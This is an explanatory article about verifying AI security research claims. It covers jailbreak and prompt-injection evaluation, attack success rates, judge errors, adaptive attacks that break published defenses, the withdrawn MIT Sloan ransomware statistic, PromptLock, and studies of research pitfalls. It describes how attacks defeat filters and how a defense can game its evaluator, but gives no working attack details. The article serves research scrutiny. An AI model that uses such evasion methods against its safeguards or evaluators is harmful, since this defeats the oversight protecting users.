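# Correcting and replicating fast empirical claims in AI security research

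## What is a fast claim in AI security, and what does it mean to correct one?

AI security is the study of how people attack AI systems and how developers protect them, and lately also of how people use AI to break into other computers. Many results in the field first appear as preprints, which are papers posted online, usually on arXiv, before or without peer review. Others appear as company reports or as scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. A *fast claim* is an empirical result that people use or cite before anyone independent has checked it. Many fast claims are correct. When one is wrong, how to correct it depends on what its authors claimed and where they published it.

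Suppose a team posts a preprint about a new filter for a chatbot whose developer trained it to refuse certain requests, such as help with a phishing email. The team takes 100 such requests and rewords them in a known way that often gets the chatbot to comply. The chatbot complies with 60 of them without the filter and one with it, so the team reports that its filter cuts attack success from 60% to 1%.

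The rewording is a kind of attack called a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce output it was trained to refuse. Another common kind is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. The filter is a defense, a method meant to stop attacks. The two percentages are attack success rates (ASRs), the share of attempts or targets that count as successes under a stated rule. The judge is the person, keyword rule or language model that decides which replies count. The team also needs a threat model, its assumptions about what the attacker knows, can access and can spend. Here the attacker might be someone who types into a web page, cannot see the filter and tries each request once.

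The team used a static attack, one fixed in advance without regard to the filter. An adaptive attacker would study the filter and search for wording that gets past it. The 1% figure applies only to the static attack, and published defenses have repeatedly failed against adaptive ones.

The percentages also depend on how successes are counted, which papers often leave vague. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a 2023 comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one, both on Llama 2 13B Chat. The 89% counted a request as a success if the most promising of 392 sampled replies passed the judge, while the 31% came from a single reply per request. The invented filter could score 1% in the preprint in two ways that differ greatly for an attacker with 392 tries. If every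 request has a 1% chance of getting through on each try, the attacker gets through with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. If one request in 100 always gets through and the other 99 never do, retrying doesn't help.

Judges also make mistakes, both missing real successes and counting failures as successes. The expected measured success rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge more often mistakes failures for successes on the first system and successes for failures on the second. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting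 Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which a defense runs the judge's own language model internally and blocks whatever that model flags, so it scores as perfectly safe by construction.

### Three kinds of claim, and what would refute them

"This attack works" is a claim that something exists. Researchers support it with a demonstration that others can repeat, and the exact success rate matters less. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such an "existence proof" from most of their criticism, since one real failure is a finding even if nobody knows how common it is. The claim fails if others follow the recipe on the same model and get only refusals, or if someone reads the replies that the judge counted as successes and finds them harmless. More often, perhaps, the claim is true but too broad. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of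 pitfalls in security research on language models, gives the example of researchers who test an attack on a small open Llama model with 8 billion parameters and then claim that it works on much larger commercial models such as GPT.

"This defense holds" is a claim about every attack that the threat model allows, including those nobody has invented yet. One counterexample refutes it, but no number of failed attacks can prove it. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, builds a general argument on this asymmetry: an observer can see a system fail but can't observe that it will never fail. Taken literally, the claim is already false for the invented filter, since one request got through. It would presumably be weakened to a claim that attackers within the threat model succeed about 1% of the time. A single adaptive attack that works on 70 of the 100 requests would refute that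 too.

All this assumes that the authors wrote down their threat model. In older research on image classifiers, the attacker could typically change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, so everyone could agree on whether an attack was within bounds. Rando and colleagues observe that researchers who work on language models almost always leave the attacker's inputs unbounded, and that safety has no formal definition. Authors who never stated their limits can declare each successful attack out of scope after the fact. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, illustrate the problem with the claim that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge. The speaker can count every Scotsman who abstains as confirmation and dismiss any who takes sugar as not a true Scotsman. They propose stating beforehand what evidence would count against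 the claim.

A defense claim can also expire. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) states that "all security claims have a lifetime." A filter that survived every attack known in March may fail against one discovered later.

"Every chatbot needs this filter" looks similar, but it is a claim of necessity. To refute it, someone would have to point to a chatbot that is secure without the filter, and by the argument above, nobody can observe that a chatbot is secure. Herley concludes that correction in security works in only one direction, because people can cite new or merely imagined attacks to argue for a protective measure, but no observation can show that the measure is unnecessary.

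"AI now does X in the wild" is a claim about the world that requires a sound sample and sound labels, so a single demonstration or counterexample can't settle it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model Claude to carry out 80–90% of an espionage campaign that the company had detected that September, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per hacking campaign. Counting steps, working hours or requests sent would each give a different percentage, and someone had to label each piece of work as the machine's or the human's. An outsider would need the company's records to repeat the count. Even a perfect count would describe only one operation. To show what attackers in general now do, a researcher needs many operations, and can't choose them just because one company happened to notice them.

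### Checking a claim a second time

Reproducing a result means rerunning the original code and data to see whether the same number appears, while replicating it means testing the same claim with new code, data or conditions. For the invented filter, a second group that reruns the team's scripts and gets 1% has shown that the team reported its experiment correctly. The group has learned nothing about adaptive attacks, because it ran the same static one. Only a replication with a new attack can test the broader claim.

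The words "replicated" and "reproduced" once had each other's meanings in computing. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, and its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records the swap. A "replicated" badge from before May 2020 means what "reproduced" means now.

A failed reproduction can be hard to interpret. Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024), in *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, tried to rerun a published toolkit that checks how well small image classifiers withstand tampering. Outdated software and memory limits stopped most of the toolkit from running, but they got 16 tests more or less working. For one classifier, the published accuracy was 35.87% and theirs was 28%. They treat the gap as a deficiency of the original study. But every figure they reproduced is a whole percentage, which would be consistent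 with testing on only 100 images, and with so few images a gap of eight points could be due to chance.

With language models, the object of study may also have changed. Many leading models are hosted, meaning that the company runs them on its own servers and outsiders reach them through a website or a programming interface. Companies update these models without notice, often under the same name. If a paper identifies its model only as "GPT-4" when it could have given a dated version such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, nobody can tell which system was tested. *Chasing Shadows* classes this as model ambiguity. Even if the paper gives the date, that version may no longer be available.

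Publication also changes the system being studied. Attackers can see from a published defense what they need to work around, and Rando and colleagues note that developers often patch a model against a specific attack as soon as someone reports it. Patching protects users, but a skeptic who tries the attack a month later and fails cannot tell whether the original result was wrong or the developer fixed the flaw. Some researchers also withhold their code or exact prompts so that criminals cannot use them. This precaution may be reasonable, but it means that anyone checking the result has to rebuild the attack from a description, and if the rebuilt version fails, the fault may lie in the rebuilding.

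### Forms of correction

Suppose a second group breaks the invented filter and gets 70 of the 100 requests through. The first team's simplest response is to post a new version of the preprint that includes the new result. It can also withdraw the paper. On arXiv, withdrawal adds a notice and a reason, but the earlier text stays available, according to the help page *Withdrawing an article*.

Journals have more formal ways to correct a paper. An erratum or corrigendum fixes an error that leaves the conclusions standing. A retraction tells readers that they should no longer rely on the paper, which normally stays online with a mark on it. An expression of concern covers credible doubts that the evidence has not yet settled. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* sets out the criteria that many publishers follow, under which a retraction requires clear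 evidence of misconduct or of unreliable findings. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, adds removal, where the publisher takes the text down, and uses "withdrawal" only for an author's request before publication. An article withdrawn in that sense never entered the record, whereas a withdrawn preprint did, and people may have been citing it for a year.

None of these instruments fits a broken defense very well. The filter did cut success from 60% to 1% against the attack the team ran. Nobody faked data or made an arithmetic error, but the team generalized too far, and editors could disagree about whether that makes the findings "unreliable". In practice, the correction usually has to come from a published rebuttal, a separate paper in which someone else shows the failure, and the original stays unchanged.

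Readers of a paper may never see its rebuttal. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, report that the largest machine learning conferences generally cannot attach an erratum to a paper or force its withdrawal. Critics turn to blogs and social media, where no independent expert checks the criticism either. Even a critique in a peer-reviewed outlet can go largely unnoticed. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues cite one, of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a classifier), that had received 2% as many citations as its target. They chose their cases to support their argument for a new conference track, and they acknowledge that some of their evidence is anecdotal, though the lack of correction procedures is easier to verify than the anecdotes.

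A clean record is therefore weak evidence that published work is sound. Oppenlaender counted 354 retractions by ACM, a major publisher of computing research, in a database covering 1997 to early 2026, and 98.3% of them related to one incident. Data concerns are among the most common reasons for retraction elsewhere, but they do not appear among ACM's reasons, even though ACM very likely published some unsound data in those almost thirty years.

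The last form is the silent edit, where someone changes the text without leaving a note. Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity*, track cases where scientific publishers did this to published articles, and stress how hard such changes are to find. The edit may well make the text more accurate, but anyone who relied on the earlier wording won't know it changed. Company web pages pose a related problem even when an edit carries a note, because news reports keep the figure they first copied. LexisNexis (2025) gave the speed of the Claude espionage campaign as thousands of requests per second. Anthropic's page now reads "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which is far slower.

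### Publishing before review

The case for publishing quickly is strongest when an attack is real. While a paper waits for reviewers, people keep using the vulnerable system, and anyone else who has found the flaw can exploit it. Rando and colleagues, who otherwise criticize loose evaluation harshly, accept that demonstrating an attack on an ill-defined problem is worthwhile when the potential harm is clear and immediate. The hosted model in the paper may also no longer exist by the time reviewers finish.

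Peer review also provides less certainty than outsiders tend to assume. Conference reviewers are mostly unpaid and have several weeks, and one conference, NeurIPS, received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, by the count that Schaeffer and colleagues cite. Few reviewers could build an adaptive attack in that time. In 2022, another conference, ICML, gave an outstanding paper award to work claiming that a data-compression technique protected privacy. Carlini and colleagues answered that the method did no better than a naive baseline and that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the result. A public preprint might get a flawed defense broken sooner than three assigned reviewers would, because it can reach the one person who knows how to break it.

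But errors are hard to withdraw once they are public. Oppenlaender cites studies that found retracted research still circulating in the literature and in policy documents, and a notable rise in retracted drug-treatment papers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those are mostly journal articles, so they are better evidence about hurried review than about the absence of review, but preprints go through even fewer checks before reaching readers. In security, a company that installs the hypothetical filter because of the 1% figure may drop another protection it now thinks redundant. A false alarm about an attack also does harm if Herley is right that, once people adopt a protective measure, no evidence could lead them to remove it. A true report of an attack that includes working details helps criminals before it helps anyone who has to wait for a patch. Researchers can reduce this last harm by telling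 the developer privately first, but that delays publication without adding any check on whether the claim is correct.

These considerations matter to different degrees for the three kinds of claim. Someone with access to the right model version can test a reported attack in an afternoon, so an error can be caught quickly if the researchers share enough to repeat the attack. A figure about AI use in the wild may rest on records that only one company holds, which reviewers would not see even after months of ordinary peer review. Posting a defense early is useful mainly because it invites people to break it. That only works if the researchers release the filter with the paper, and if nobody installs it in the meantime on the assumption that others have already tried and failed to break it.

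## How does an unreviewed claim reach the press, products and policy?

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper finished in April 2025, attributed 80.83% of the ransomware events recorded in 2024 to "threat actors utilizing AI" (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). Michael Siegel and Sander Zeijlemaker, of the research consortium Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, wrote it with Vidit Baxi and Sharavanan Raajah of Safe Security, a cyber risk management company that Baxi had co-founded. By September the trade press was reporting that AI powered four out of five ransomware attacks. MIT Sloan took the paper down around the start of November.

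A working paper is in effect a preprint that an institution posts on its own site, so no outside reviewer had to approve this one. Its claim about attackers in the wild was based on a sample and a set of labels, and anyone could have examined both in the PDF.

### How the authors arrived at 80.83%

Siegel and colleagues call eight ransomware groups "AI-enabled" and count every incident attributed to those groups, which comes to 2,272 out of 2,811. They describe no test for whether AI played a part in a given attack. LockBit, the largest group, contributes 815 incidents, and all 815 count even if its members used AI in only one of them, or only to translate their emails.

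The evidence for the labels is also thin, with one footnote for each of the eight groups. Four of the footnotes lead to general advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and only two lead to pages with AI in the title. One of those pages is a warning that the Akira group was "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025, which is a forecast and so poor evidence about 2024. The other is a report by the security company Check Point on FunkSec, the smallest of the eight groups, with 74 incidents, or 2.6% of the total.

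The total of 2,811 is also odd, because it is exactly the sum of the 2024 column in Siegel and colleagues' table of ten groups' incidents by year. A reader would take it for all the ransomware incidents recorded in the period.

| Group | Incidents in 2024 | Counted as AI-enabled |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | yes |
| RansomHub | 548 | yes |
| Play | 340 | no |
| Akira | 314 | yes |
| Medusa | 199 | no |
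| BlackBasta | 189 | yes |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 155 | yes |
| Cactus | 93 | yes |
| DragonForce | 84 | yes |
| FunkSec | 74 | yes |
| Total | 2,811 | 2,272 |

The 80.83% figure appears to be the incidents of eight groups divided by the incidents of ten. If so, the denominator leaves out every other ransomware group, and the figure isn't a share of all ransomware attacks, even if the labels are accurate. The table's heading calls all ten groups "AI associated", which would make the share 100%. The paper also gives the percentage for 2024 in one sentence and for 2023–2024 in another, but over both years the ten groups had 5,562 incidents.

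This takes a few minutes to find with a calculator, but it seems to be missing from both the enthusiastic coverage in September and the critical coverage after the withdrawal.

Siegel and colleagues also treat familiar criminal habits as signs of AI, a standard so loose that nearly every ransomware group would meet it. They credit AI models with LockBit's practice of starting encryption at night, on weekends or during holidays, when few staff are watching, though people can time attacks this way without AI. They also cite WannaCry and NotPetya, two pieces of self-spreading malware from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

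### From "utilizing AI" to "powered by AI"

The claim grew stronger within the paper, before any journalist saw it. On page 8 the authors attribute the events to groups that use AI, but in the executive summary they write that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", and the subtitle has "AI-Driven". Busy readers would have seen only the stronger versions.

The consortium then promoted the paper in its second-quarter newsletter. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) said the researchers had been able to "determine" that AI now powered 80% of ransomware attacks, and it urged security chiefs, policymakers and technologists to rethink their defenses.

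The figure seems to have spread much further once the business school wrote it up for the general public. Zach Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, an article on the school's website, was originally headlined "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, an extract from a news story in The Register, preserves that headline. The date of Church's article is uncertain. The Register placed it in the month before its own story, but Sivesind's *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025), published on 11 September, contains the same quotations from Siegel, so Church's article was probably out by then.

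Sivesind, writing for the trade outlet SecureWorld, reported that AI had "powered" 2,272 attacks and assured readers that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Sivesind also wrote that criminals had stopped directing attacks by hand and were deploying AI agents that could carry out whole campaigns on their own. That claim follows Siegel and colleagues, who write that AI is automating entire attack sequences. Sivesind also seems to have repeated an error from the working paper. Its text gives 155 attacks for ALPHV and 189 for BlackBasta, but the table just below swaps the two, and Sivesind gives ALPHV 189.

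Other outlets simplified the claim further. Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) reported that adversaries used AI "80.8% of the time". TechRadar, a consumer technology site, reported that only 20% of ransomware was not powered by AI. *Eight out of 10 latest ransomware attacks are AI-powered, MIT says*, in the investment magazine Mugglehead, presented the five-month-old paper as something MIT had published the week before and didn't mention Safe Security, the security company where half the authors worked.

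### Criticism and withdrawal

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who responds to hacking incidents professionally, criticized the paper on the social network Mastodon. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported that Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous" and objected that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. Beaumont monitored many of these groups and said the description was untrue. Pixel Envy's blog post *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes a further argument, that companies investigating break-ins report that attackers still get in by the classic routes, such as stolen credentials and unpatched devices.

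Marcus Hutchins, another well-known security researcher, criticized the method on LinkedIn. He wrote that the study's definition basically covered any group known to use AI for anything, and that the authors never explained how they had decided which groups met even that definition. Hutchins had tracked many of the named groups and said they did not use AI. Several others had died out before 2023, the first year the study was meant to cover.

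The decisive objection is that the paper doesn't describe its method, which anyone can confirm by reading it. The other criticisms are weaker. The paper mentions defunct groups such as Maze, REvil and Conti as examples of what AI-powered ransomware can supposedly do, but none of them is among the eight groups in the count, so deleting them would leave the 80.83% unchanged. The testimony that particular groups used no AI also came without published data. It is hard to see how anyone could be sure, since an outsider who studies a gang's malware can't tell whether a member asked a chatbot to polish a ransom note. Stolen credentials don't rule out AI either, because a criminal could use it to steal the credentials or after logging in with them.

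Beaumont also declared that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing." That soon changed. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) covers Jadepuffer, an attack in which people chose the victim, deployed the AI agent and supplied the infrastructure, but left much of the remaining work to the agent. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* (November 2026) describes an attack carried out partly by a person at a keyboard and partly by an AI agent. Baciu, who works for the security company Bitdefender, called it the first such case the team had investigated. If one security company's investigators met their first such attack only in 2026, AI agents were probably not running four-fifths of all ransomware in 2024. But this comparison leaves out gangs that used a chatbot only for their emails, so Baciu's case is stronger evidence against Sivesind's version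 of the claim than against the vaguer one in the paper.

MIT Sloan reacted quickly once the criticism spread. It replaced the paper with a note that the paper was "being updated based on some recent reviews". According to Hutchins, the link to the paper had still worked a day earlier. Church's article got its present, blander headline and an editor's note about removing references to a working paper. The editor's note does not mention the 80% figure or explain what was wrong with it.

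Siegel told reporters that the authors had received comments and were working as fast as possible on a new version. Siegel said the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare now. This position is modest and reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with a paper that puts a measurement in its subtitle. Siegel did not defend the labels in the remarks TechRadar quoted.

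Infosecurity Magazine's *Why 'AI-Powered' Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* describes the paper as temporarily pulled. But in May 2026, the editor's note on Church's article still said an update was under way. It is unclear whether a revised version ever appeared.

Coverage of the correction introduced new errors. Techzine reported that MIT Sloan had "retracted" the study, though no publisher had issued a formal retraction. Several outlets also cited Google's AI search summary, which rejected the 80% figure, as evidence against it. Techzine said the feature "automatically checks information", and Briefly called it "AI verification". A search summary written after the dispute began may simply have repeated the critics, so it adds little to their case.

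TechRadar assigned its story on the withdrawal to the reporter who had covered the original claim. As Pixel Envy pointed out, the new story said that "several outlets" had cited the paper but did not mention that TechRadar was one of them. It did not link to the earlier story, and the earlier story had no update pointing to the new one.

### The commercial ties

Critics also alleged a conflict of interest. Techzine reported that two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security and that the company was funding the collaboration. Beaumont's narrower version concerned the company's technical advisory board, whose members normally have less responsibility than directors. The paper's main text mentions neither advisory roles nor funding. Siegel's quoted reply doesn't address the allegation, which remains unconfirmed.

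Other ties were public. The title page gives Baxi's and Raajah's jobs at Safe Security. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *AI & Cybersecurity Conference 2025 Materials Packet* (2025) lists Siegel as moderator and Baxi as a speaker on a panel that May, and its biography of Baxi includes running several of the company's product functions. Siegel and colleagues advise companies to use AI to quantify their cyber risk, and in a footnote they cite a Safe Security blog post about how the company is transforming cyber risk management.

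This is probably the clearest link between the claim and a product. An alarming number appears in the first half of the paper, and in the second half the authors recommend the kind of service that one author's company sells. This doesn't show that anyone changed the number to help sell the service, and there is no record of a customer buying something because of it. But the Safe Security authors had a reason to welcome a high number, and no one without such a reason had to approve the paper before the consortium posted it.

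The consortium also had memberships to sell. Its newsletter invites readers to join for exclusive content, and Church's article ends by mentioning "membership opportunities". Mugglehead's headline credits the figure to MIT alone, which makes the university look like a neutral source.

### PromptLock, a claim with a file attached

In August 2025, shortly before the trade press took up the MIT figure, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The code was real. It carried prompts for OpenAI's language model gpt-oss:20b, which ran locally and wrote the malicious scripts on the spot, whereas ordinary malware carries its instructions as finished code. According to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*, running the model locally would help the software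 avoid detection, since it would not have to contact OpenAI's servers.

But PromptLock was a prototype built by researchers at New York University, not the work of criminals. The researchers described it in a paper under the name "Ransomware 3.0", and ESET clarified its announcement.

ESET had a specific file, and the people who had made it could recognize it. Critics of the MIT figure had nothing so easy to check, because the authors never showed that AI was used in any particular one of the 2,272 incidents. The PromptLock correction also left much of the original claim intact. The New York researchers had built software that uses a language model to write its attack as it runs, but the inference that criminals were behind it was wrong.

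That mistake could easily recur. Security companies look for new malware among files that turn up online, and those files can include realistic prototypes built by academics. If a company counts every AI-driven sample as a sign of criminal adoption, it will count some of these prototypes too.

### How company claims reach government reports

Company claims can also reach lawmakers through an official report. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs and does research for the US Congress. The summary page of GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), sent to Congress that November, gives two examples of AI-assisted attacks. In February 2026, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. In June, attackers had AI agents test malicious code against different security products to see what would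 go undetected. The source given for both examples is "GAO analysis of industry reporting". The summary does not name the companies that did the reporting or mention whether anyone outside them had checked it.

GAO handled this material more carefully than the trade press did the MIT paper. It cited individual incidents and no percentages, so a company's mistake about one incident would undermine little beyond that example. GAO also wrote "reportedly" once, interviewed people from agencies, universities and industry, and held an expert meeting over several days. On the same page, though, it lists attacks that AI agents carry out with minimal human input among "emerging trends". Two incidents can't establish a trend, so the claim presumably rests on the interviews and on GAO's reading of the literature, which may include more company reports.

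GAO probably had little else to use, because the companies that respond to attacks hold most of the records. Several of GAO's experts named insufficient data sharing as a key problem. The experts also noted that no widely accepted criteria exist for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defense. An official who refused all company-written evidence could say very little about AI in current attacks, and only after a delay.

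GAO's two examples are company reports, not preprint figures. No one seems to have counted how often laws, guidance or testimony in this field rely on unreviewed papers or company reports, so it is unclear how typical GAO is. The 80.83% figure was certainly meant for policymakers, since the consortium's newsletter addressed them by name, but there is no record of whether any of them acted on it.

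### What carried the number

The MIT paper is a single case, and it is well known because it collapsed, so we can't tell from it which features mattered most. The number must have helped, because a figure with two decimal places looks measured and "80%" fits in a headline. Siegel later said that AI use is increasing and someone should find a way to measure it. That summary would have been much closer to the evidence, but it would have drawn very little attention.

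The MIT name probably helped the claim spread just as much. Several outlets put it in the headline or the first sentence, and a busy reporter might reasonably have assumed that the university had checked the work. The claim also fit recent news. In late August 2025, Anthropic had reported on a criminal who used Claude to steal data from dozens of victims, and Mugglehead mentioned that case in the same article as the MIT figure. Readers who had just learned of a real attack with AI had less reason to doubt a statistic about thousands of such attacks.

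Similar headlines kept appearing after the withdrawal. Palmer's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (July 2026) covered a survey of ransomware victims. CBS News published *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* in October. THE Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Theaten Employees' Families* (2026) appears to cover the same study, which it attributes to Semperis, a security company.

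These surveys improve on the MIT paper in one respect, because readers can tell that the answers came from organizations that had been through a ransomware attack. But victims mostly see the results of an attack, and many would have to guess whether the attackers used AI. The 84% is also the share of surveyed victims who reported that criminals had used AI against them, as the CBS article's first sentence makes clear, but the headline presents it as a share of attacks. An organization that suffered five attacks and suspected AI in one of them would count toward the 84%, so the share of attacks that used AI could be far lower.

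## How common are errors and unreproducible results in this research?

The bad ransomware figure from MIT Sloan is a single case, so it doesn't show how many other papers are equally weak. Two teams looked for questionable methods and found some in every paper they read, and a third could not get most of the published code to run. But nobody seems to have measured how often the conclusions of AI security papers are false, which is probably less common than either of these problems.

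### Ten pitfalls in 30 papers

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known early count of such errors. It covers machine learning used as a security tool, such as for detecting malware or network intruders, and mostly predates research on chatbots. The team checked 30 papers from the previous ten years of the four leading security conferences for ten "pitfalls", common mistakes that can make a result look better than it is. Two reviewers read each paper and resolved doubtful cases in its favor.

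Every paper had at least three pitfalls. The most common was sampling bias, in 90% of the papers, where the data don't represent the situation in which people would use the system. Next was data snooping, in 73%, where a model benefits from information it would not have in practice, such as the test data or examples from the future. More than half of the papers tested their system only in the lab, and similar shares chose an unsuitable performance measure or neglected attackers who would target the system itself.

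The remaining pitfalls are inaccurate labels, reliance on irrelevant features, settings tuned on the test data, no comparison with a simple method, and the base rate fallacy, which here means judging a detector without considering how rare attacks are. If there are 100 harmless events for every attack, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events will produce about as many false alarms as real ones.

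These percentages include papers where a pitfall was only partly present. The papers' authors had discussed just 22% of the instances. Arp and colleagues then surveyed the authors, and 49 of 135 replied. All 49 conceded that their paper might suffer from at least one pitfall, and they named 2.77 on average. Harsh reviewing alone therefore does not explain the findings, although the replies covered only 13 of the 30 papers.

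The team also re-tested published systems in four areas to see how much the pitfalls mattered.

- **Android malware.** Researchers often combine harmless apps from Google Play with malware from Chinese app stores, so a detector can score well by telling the stores apart. When the malware also came from Google Play, the share that one detector, DREBIN, caught fell from 96% to 85%. Its accuracy barely moved, because most of the apps were harmless anyway.
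- **Identifying programmers by their code.** The usual data come from a programming contest where people paste the same personal template into every entry. Deleting unused code from the test files cut the accuracy of two systems by 48%. After retraining on cleaned files, they were only 6% and 7% below their original accuracy.
- **Network intrusion.** Kitsune, a detector built from neural networks, caught 88.2% of the malicious traffic in one dataset at a false alarm rate of one in 1,000. A simple rule that only counted data packets caught 99.6%.
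- **Software vulnerabilities.** A neural network called VulDeePecker found 81.8% of the vulnerable code snippets. A much smaller and simpler model found 96.3% with the same rate of false alarms.

How much an error matters depends on what the paper claimed. People do seem to have a recognizable coding style, so that claim still holds, though the reported figure should be somewhat lower. Kitsune still detects the attack, but its result on this dataset gives no reason to prefer a complicated detector to a counter. Arp and colleagues themselves wrote that all 30 papers made excellent contributions.

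### Rerunning the code

In *Get in Researchers; We’re Measuring Reproducibility* (2023), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether the published code gives the published result. They spent over eight person-years on 744 machine learning papers that appeared at the same four conferences between 2013 and 2022. They found code for 298 papers, or 40%. They followed the instructions for each, allowed up to an hour for repairs and ten hours for training, and accepted any result within 5% of the published figure.

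Of the 298 sets of code, 56% did not run, 20% gave the published result, and 4% gave a different one. Most of the rest ran but lacked some input or produced nothing that the team could compare with the paper. For example, one program printed only "DONE!" when it should have demonstrated a performance gain.

Of the results that the team could compare, 84% were the same. The counts for the four conferences add up to 59 matches and 11 mismatches (they also sum to slightly more than 298, so a few may be off). Of all 744 papers, the team confirmed about 8% and contradicted about 1.5%. The team did not determine whether the numbers in the other 90% were right, so the 20% does not mean that 80% of the papers failed a test. Some of the 11 mismatches might come from the ten-hour limit, since certain models needed months of training.

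When code won't run, the cause is often just its age. In the partial rerun of a robustness toolkit mentioned earlier, Moulton and colleagues had to find an older computer with the same graphics card as the original team's before their tests worked. Under a one-hour limit, that toolkit would almost certainly have counted as broken.

A match doesn't show that the original code was correct, because a bug in it will produce the same wrong number every time. Olszewski and colleagues say they could not judge whether the code was correct. They cite a study closer to replication, in which Raff wrote new code from the descriptions in 255 general machine learning papers from 1984 to 2017 and got the reported results for 62% of them. Some of the failures may have come from papers that described a sound result vaguely.

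### Nine pitfalls in research on language models

*Chasing Shadows*, published in December 2025, applies the approach of Arp and colleagues to language models. Arp and two coauthors of the earlier study also worked on it, so the two studies are not fully independent. Fifteen researchers examined 72 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 and 2024. They describe these as all the papers at eight leading security and software engineering conferences in which a language model was essential to the work. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls.

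"Present" means a pitfall occurs throughout the paper, and "partly present" means it affects part of the method. Reviewers chose "likely present" when they strongly suspected a pitfall but had no explicit evidence. A dash in the table means the study gives no count.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Present | Partly present | Likely present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Researchers train on web data without checking for planted material | 3 | – | 17 |
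| Label inaccuracy | A language model labels the data and nobody checks the labels | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Data leakage | The model trains on test data or on information it wouldn't have in practice | 15 | 5 | 27 |
| Model collapse | Researchers train on model-written data, which can degrade the new model | 10 | – | – |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on features unrelated to the task | 4 | 1 | 17 |
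| Context truncation | The input is too long for the model, so part of it is lost | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Prompt sensitivity | Researchers use a single fixed or vague prompt, though wording affects results | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Surrogate fallacy | Researchers generalize to models they didn't test | 14 | 19 | 1 |
| Model ambiguity | The paper doesn't identify the exact model version | 53 | 9 | – |

Each of the 72 papers had at least one pitfall that was fully or partly present. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the cases. The study's abstract describes this as a share of the pitfalls "present", but the calculation also includes those marked "likely present", and the papers discussed only one of those 74 suspected cases. Among the cases that were fully or partly present, they discussed 40 of 183, or 22%, the same share that Arp and colleagues found. Authors may therefore be no less candid than they were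 in the earlier study.

The labels also involved a good deal of judgment. Agreement between reviewers averaged 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though discussion between the two reviewers settled most disagreements. The study contains some small errors, such as reporting data leakage in 57% of the papers in one place and 65% in another, when the counts support 65%.

### What the four experiments found

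The team then ran four experiments to show how pitfalls can distort results.

The experiment on *data leakage* used CodeT5+, a small model for code, which the team trained to recognize vulnerable functions in three public datasets. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable) and recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags):

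F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When the team added 20% of the test data to the training data, F1 rose by about 0.08 to 0.11, and it kept rising almost in a straight line as they added more. Suppose a model flags 100 functions as vulnerable, 60 of them correctly, and misses 20 other vulnerable ones. Its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is about 0.67. The same 20% leak would raise its F1 to about 0.75 to 0.78, though the model would be no better at finding vulnerabilities in new code.

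Subtracting 0.1 from the results of every paper with suspected leakage would be a mistake, because the team trained the model on the leaked functions and their answers ten times. A commercial model may have been trained on the same code from the web only once, without the answers.

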